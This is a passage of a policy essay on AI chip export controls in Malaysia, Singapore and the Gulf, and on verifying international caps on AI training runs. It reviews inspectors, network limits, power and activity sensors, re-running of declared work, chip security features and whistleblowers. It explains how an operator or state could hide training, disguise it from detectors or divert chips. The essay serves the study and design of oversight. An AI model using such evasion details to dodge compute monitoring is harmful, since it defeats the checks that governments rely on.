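If 5,000 of the H100s had gone to Shenzhen and the rest ran at full power, the site would draw as much electricity as if all the chips were there and running at half power. Meter readings would reveal an empty building but not the loss of 100 chips.

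The import figures are more promising because Malaysia can compare them with its export permits. If operators declare 10,000 imported chips and the ministry has issued permits to export 300, then 9,700 should still be in the country, apart from any that operators have scrapped. Somebody would then have to check that those chips are there. Johari has not said whether operators must give serial numbers or whether officials will visit the data centres.

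Johari said the duty will apply only to chips under American export controls (The Jakarta Post, *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says*, 2026). His ministry does not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, finds this understandable, because most operators have confidentiality agreements and some only provide the building. The government expects to bring the data centre bill to Parliament in 2027. The American deadline for existing Chinese rentals is 17 February, so operators will probably have to apply to BIS before Malaysia has a law for collecting the same information.

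Johari has offered to confirm facts for American officials who ask. He says he has seen no evidence of illegal re-exports by data centre tenants, and wants names and shipping manifests before he acts. BIS can get delivery records from suppliers and Malaysia can grant access to data centres, so a joint check of one suspicious site against its delivery list would achieve more than either government could alone.

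### Singapore

Ministers in Singapore have said the country has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but it does prosecute companies and people who lie. In early 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had deceived server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. The servers, worth about $390 million, had gone on to Malaysia.

A fraud charge fits a false end-user statement well, and prosecutors don't need to prove that anyone broke the EAR. It is less useful against an operator that tells its supplier it is renting chips to a Chinese company, because the operator has deceived nobody. Singapore has also helped with inspections. For example, its officers went with BIS agents to Megaspeed.

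Singapore is on the list of five despite this cooperation. Both Singapore and the UAE have joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that want to secure the supply chain for AI and chips. Yet a Singaporean operator faces case-by-case review, while an unapproved Emirati operator has a presumption of approval. Singapore's much larger role in the chip trade may explain some of the difference, but BIS has not published a comparison of how well the two countries enforce their rules.

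### Whether the Gulf deals improve security

Supporters argue that the deals secure better conduct than a ban would. The Middle East Institute's memo presents the Gulf as a place where American cloud companies can serve Asia and Africa from sites that Washington has approved, and warns that other countries may otherwise choose Chinese technology. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said in July 2025 that he knew the Gulf states would honour their security agreements, The National (2025) reported.

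G42's record gives this view some support. It gave up Huawei equipment, accepted audits by Microsoft and offered to let American officials watch its chips. A permanent ban would have given it no reason to do any of this. But G42 made the first two concessions while it still needed a licence for every large order, so they support making access conditional rather than trusting the company.

Critics can point out that the UAE offered more than security. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the July exemption, it cited the UAE's support for an American military operation and its promise to match its own AI construction with investment in the United States, neither of which makes chips in Abu Dhabi harder to divert. At the February hearing, Democrats also asked about a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon that had bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency venture,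 months before the chip approvals. Helberg rejected the implication, and nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

Sheikh Tahnoon's two positions are a problem even if everyone is honest, because an Emirati official who discovered a violation at G42 would have to act against a company chaired by the national security adviser, who is also the president's brother. The UAE's promise to supervise G42 is therefore much weaker than a promise by Malaysia to supervise a private operator. The American companies on the campus and BIS's export control officer in the country are more independent.

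The two sides could settle part of the argument by publishing the conditions, which would let outsiders compare G42's duties with the nineteen paragraphs of the withdrawn programme. The Middle East Institute, which supports the deals, calls the security requirements a "vague mandate" that Commerce should make public. Outsiders would also need audit results to know whether G42 complies, but there is little record to audit yet because the first chips had arrived only by May 2026.

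### Sovereignty

Host governments have reasons to resist even well-designed conditions. A rental that is legal in Malaysia may need permission from the US government, and Malaysian companies face a licence requirement in their own country that American competitors there do not face. If Malaysia's disclosure law follows the American list of controlled chips, BIS will change Malaysian companies' duties whenever it revises the list. Saudi negotiators accepted safeguards but refused to go beyond certain limits, which Al Majalla treats as a matter of technological sovereignty.

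BIS wrote in the July rule that G42 and Core42 will have to apply for renewed approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by TNW. G42 would not comment. American ownership would make the company easier for BIS to punish, but the UAE would have given up control of its leading AI company to get access to chips.

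The United States answers that no country has to buy these chips and that a seller may set conditions. That is fair for a new purchase, but less convincing for an operator that bought its chips lawfully in 2024 and learned in November 2026 that it needs a licence to keep its existing customers. Malaysia has nevertheless told its operators to comply, even while its ministry was still asking the US government what the rule meant.

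## Verification when the operator is not trusted

If the Johor operator secretly sends 100 chips to Shenzhen, it has to hide this from the Malaysian police, its suppliers and most of its own staff. If the Malaysian government ordered the shipment, the police would help to hide it. The duties described so far rely on someone with power over the data centre wanting the rule to work, and there may be no such person when the government itself ordered the shipment.

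When the operator is not trusted, its own evidence is worth little. The operator chooses what to record in its logs and repeats those records in its reports to a regulator. Staff vetting can make things worse, because an operator that plans to cheat can use it to pick people who will keep quiet. Useful evidence has to come from equipment, people or records that the operator doesn't control, and it has to show what the chips did as well as where they are.

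Research on this problem mostly concerns agreements between rival states. Suppose the United States and China agree to ban training runs above 10^24 operations. An American operator declares a cluster of 10,000 H100s in Iowa and says that it only serves existing models to the public. A Chinese inspector has to confirm this, while an American inspector does the same at a cluster in Guizhou. At 40% of the chips' full 16-bit speed, the Iowa cluster could reach the cap in about 70 hours, so a banned run could start and finish between weekly visits.

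### What the inspector has to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, breaks the inspector's task into four claims:

1. The chips did the work that the operator declared.
2. The agreement allows that work.
3. The chips did no other large job.
4. The country has no large clusters that it failed to declare.

A state that wants to cheat will look for the claim that inspectors check least well, so strong evidence for three claims doesn't make up for weak evidence for the fourth.

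Three proposals from 2024 and 2025 describe how to get this evidence. Scher and Thiergart reviewed dozens of mechanisms in November 2024 and estimated how feasible each was and how long it would take to develop. Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on the network, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They intend each layer to cover all four claims by itself, so that states using several layers can still check the claims if one fails.

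The most detailed legal text comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that building superintelligence (the industry's term for AI beyond human ability) too early could lead to human extinction. Their draft bans training above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring from 10^22. Article VII puts every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, under continuous on-site verification. If inspectors can't be sure what the chips are doing, the operator has to switch them off.

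| Place | 2024 review | Six layers | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the building | Inspectors, cameras, guarded exits | Cameras and design checks, as supplements | Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras |
| Around the chips | Power readings, limits on network speed | Network taps, power and other sensors | Power, heat and network readings, limits on network speed |
| In or beside the chips | Secure processors that monitor or restrict work | Features that sign a record of the work | Similar features, including a remote off-switch |
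| At a separate site | Re-running of declared work | Re-running of declared work | Re-running of declared work |
| Among people | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence |

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI through its chips. Seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspicious sites), but only three include re-running.

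### Inspectors, cameras and building plans

Scher and Thiergart rate physical inspection as highly feasible in less than a year. In Iowa, inspectors would count the chips and check their unique identifiers, using the sampling described earlier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also classes inspections as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. Because the cluster can reach the cap in 70 hours, some inspectors would have to stay on site. Scher and colleagues cite two US precedents for this. The nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and slaughterhouses can't operate without a government inspector present.

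Inspectors could use cameras to monitor a room when they are not there. Data centres already have many cameras, but the operator controls the recordings, so inspectors would need their own, with casings that show damage if anyone opens them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, already works this way, with over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

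The IAEA also compares nuclear facilities with their plans, and visits during construction, to check for hidden rooms or pipes. Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres, where a hidden room could hold an undeclared cluster. The check is easiest while the walls are open. If the Iowa building is already finished, inspectors would have to measure the rooms and trace the power cables and cooling pipes.

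These checks can establish that 10,000 H100s are in the building and that nobody has moved them or changed their cables, but not whether the chips are training a model. Even inspection becomes hard at the highest standard. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a four-level scale for AI audits whose top level combines short-notice inspections with continuous monitoring for deception. The scale's creators call that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

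### Limiting and measuring the chips

As explained earlier, chips have to exchange much more data to train a model than to serve one. Groups of chips that train a model together usually exchange gradients, the numbers that determine how each parameter should change. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one set of gradients fills 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. A group of chips that serves a chatbot mainly sends text. If it answers 10,000 users at once and each receives 200 bytes a second:

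10,000 × 200 bytes = 2 megabytes a second

200 gigabytes ÷ 2 megabytes a second = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

The chips would need more than a day to share one set of gradients over a connection limited to that speed, and in a large training run they normally do this many thousands of times.

Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a cluster into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods. Inspectors would need special network equipment and cameras, but no access to the operator's code. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible in under a year and consider it one of the best options if states need an agreement soon. However, limits that suit text could prevent the operator from serving images or video. The pods would also have to be smaller under the draft agreement's low cap. At 40% of full speed, 128 H100s would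 reach 10^24 operations in about 228 days, whereas 16 would need two to five years, depending on the number format and how efficiently the chips are used.

Inspectors can use sensors to check the operator's account of what the chips are doing. One approach, which Kimpson tested, compares a chip's activity with a recording of permitted work. Scher and Thiergart rate this approach as highly feasible in under two years. Running continuously, Kimpson's monitor detected all 188 periods of training hidden within declared work, typically three seconds after each began. However, if the recording were corrupted, the monitor could miss training and show no sign of a fault. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely, and temporary access to the code would help them.

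Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 extra recordings in which they tried to disguise training. Their improved detector had seen none of the four kinds of disguise before, but it caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three of them. Two single-chip experiments are not enough evidence to justify installing 10,000 sensors in Iowa. Baker, Kulp and colleagues also warn that small margins of error might require a sensor for every data centre AI chip in the world, or millions of sensors.

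Small gaps in the accounts matter because the cap is low. A run of 10^24 operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours at 40% of peak speed, just under a tenth of what the Iowa cluster provides in a month. The hypothetical accounts in the section on logging left 400,000 chip-hours unexplained, so two such months would leave enough unexplained chip-hours for a banned run.

Inspectors could also monitor the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway on every external connection that calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, of all the data passing through and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The operator has to keep the data. Months later, the inspector can pick a hash and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. Each side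 can observe the parts of the gateway it doesn't trust, so the two states don't need to agree on a chip they both trust.

In Iowa, a hidden training run could still happen behind the gateway, but the operator would struggle to get the finished model out over the network. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway is still only a design, and it depends on cameras and inspectors to rule out other connections. It also does nothing about undeclared clusters.

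### Re-running declared work

An inspector can test whether the operator's declaration is true by re-running part of the declared work. For a training run, the operator keeps the code, the data and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. The inspector picks a segment at random, and a separate cluster repeats it from one saved copy and compares the result with the next saved copy. For the Iowa cluster, the inspector would pick some of the answers it sent to users, run the same requests through the declared model and check whether the answers match. Repeating a small sample takes far less computing than the original work.

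Both governments have to trust the separate cluster. The inspector's side supplies and guards the hardware, so that the results are reliable. The operator's side controls everything that leaves the room, perhaps allowing only "match" or "no match", so that the model stays secret. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order". They rate re-running as moderately feasible and expect it to take one to five years to develop.

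Repeated work also doesn't always give identical results. *DiFR* (2025) explains that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

A chip that serves many users at once may change the order of its calculations depending on how busy it is. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which word a model produces, and every later word may then differ too. An inspector who expects some mismatches can't easily tell whether a particular one is innocent or the result of a false declaration.

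This problem now looks much more manageable for inference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting a language model's outputs bit for bit on four types of NVIDIA chip, including the A100 and the H100. The inspector has to know the conditions that affect the order of the calculations, so the operator would need to record them for every request. The experiment covered inference, which is what the Iowa operator declares. It doesn't show that a large training run would match as exactly.

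A perfect match proves that the declared work is genuine, but the chips may also have done undeclared work. To rule that out, the inspector still needs sensors, network limits or compute accounting.

### Security features in the chips

Chips that signed a complete record of their own work would give the most precise evidence, but one side would have to trust the other's hardware. Officials may doubt records from a rival country's chips, whether American NVIDIA chips in Iowa or Chinese Huawei chips in Guizhou.

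Existing hardware security features have a poor record. Baker, Kulp and colleagues note that researchers broke a highly certified Intel security module in 2020, and cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's equivalent technologies. Manufacturers can't repair some flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

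Scher and Thiergart think it would be quicker to put a secure processor beside each existing chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They rate such devices as moderately feasible in two to five years. Scher and colleagues also expect good on-chip mechanisms to take two to five years, but hope that states could fit them to existing chips in one or two years if they already knew where those chips were. Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of a remote off-switch, so that a rival could not use it as a weapon.

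### Whistleblowers

Inspectors can learn more from one conversation with an engineer who knows that a cluster is training a model than from a building full of sensors. Scher and Thiergart rate both whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible in less than a year. Large projects have many potential witnesses. Baker, Kulp and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They suggest letting employees see some of what their employer has declared, so that they can report false statements. They also suggest that staff meet inspectors regularly in person, so that nobody stands out by asking for a meeting.

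*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model for rewarding whistleblowers. The commission gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Its informants mostly fear losing their jobs, but someone who exposes a secret state project may fear prison. Scher and colleagues therefore propose asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and would treat retaliation as a breach of the agreement.

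It is unclear how well personnel-based methods would work in a country that watches its engineers closely. A state could restrict a secret project to a few trusted people, and as AI takes over more of the engineering, the project will need fewer of them. Even so, states could use these methods sooner than the rest of the six layers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think that determined states could probably get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

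### Clusters nobody declared

Even complete certainty about Iowa would say nothing about a second cluster in Nevada. Scher and colleagues estimate how easily governments could find one, and their estimates can be set beside the time each cluster would need to reach the cap:

| H100s in the cluster | How easy to find | Time to reach 10^24 operations at 40% speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | 7 hours |
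| 10,000 | Probably possible to find | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 29 days |
| 100 | May be quite difficult | 10 months |

Governments might fail to find a cluster that could break the cap within a month. Satellite images can help find the largest sites, but they don't reliably distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one.

All three proposals therefore include tracking chips. Scher and Thiergart note that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory to a declared data centre. Under the draft agreement, states would have 120 days to gather their clusters into declared facilities. They would update a register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any transfer. A broken chip would count as working until an official had certified its destruction, which would close the gap in write-offs in the withdrawn American programme.

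Chips already in use are harder to account for, because there is no central record of the millions sold. Smugglers may have taken 140,000 into China in 2024, enough to fill 14 clusters of about 10,000 chips each. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes testing location checks and similar tools in export enforcement first. The tools could help the US Bureau of Industry and Security now, and states would learn how well they work before relying on them in a treaty.

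When evidence points to a particular building, the draft agreement allows a challenge inspection. The host state must open the site within 24 hours, and each state can face up to 20 of these inspections a year. However, the agreement's Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China. As written, either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that convention's council vote against it. Even so, no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

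### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The International Atomic Energy Agency's monitoring of more than 700 declared facilities shows that states will accept foreign cameras and inspectors in sensitive places. But inspection has limits, and the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. Scher and colleagues note that the agency's system doesn't protect whistleblowers from their own governments.

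Chips are harder for inspectors to identify than nuclear material, which gives off radiation and leaves traces that a laboratory can detect. Chips have no such signature, and from a distance they look like any other computer hardware. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that arms inspectors compare physical measurements with objective standards, while nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system will cause harm. An inspector might confirm the size of a training run without learning whether the resulting model is dangerous.

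Nuclear thresholds also last longer. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall much from year to year, but Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls to a third each year. After three years, a run of about 3.7 × 10^22 operations would match one of 10^24 today. They propose restricting research into better algorithms as well, but this is much harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that chips and data centres are the only inputs to such research with a noticeable physical presence, and that it needs relatively few chips.

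### Secrecy and decentralised training

The American government would probably object strongly to Chinese inspectors in a data centre in the United States, because the cluster may hold model weights worth billions of dollars and the operator may also work for the military. Baker, Kulp and colleagues answer that inspectors can work under escort, as nuclear inspectors have for decades, and that re-running computations needs to reveal only whether the results match. States could also choose inspectors from neutral countries, although a new international body would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services.

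The draft agreement lets sensitive sites accept more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. That may be the only way to get military data centres into an agreement, but it weakens inspection where a state may have the most to hide and relies more on automated methods, which are the least mature. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping AI data centres away from military sites and other computing, which would at least reduce what an inspector could see by accident.

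Decentralised training is a more direct threat to the technical checks. If developers learn to train large models efficiently over slow connections, network limits will stop working and small clusters will matter more. Scher and Thiergart already think that several sites with around 5,000 chips each might combine for a large run, so inspectors may need to monitor quite small data centres. The draft agreement goes much further by setting its threshold at 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and banning research into training methods that would work outside monitored facilities. Many universities and ordinary companies would then be subject to international inspections.

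Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue that chain-of-custody checks and whistleblowers would still work if a state spread its training over many sites, because the state would still need chips and would probably need more accomplices. They accept that no limit on computing can hold forever, but think verification gives governments time to prepare for new AI abilities before they spread.

Even if the Iowa operator's declaration is true, its existing models could be doing AI research, which a cap on training doesn't restrict. Scher and colleagues wrote that models in August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption is already out of date, because leading developers now use AI for a growing share of their research. The inspector would have to find out what the models in Iowa were working on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder to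 verify than whether the cluster is training a new one.
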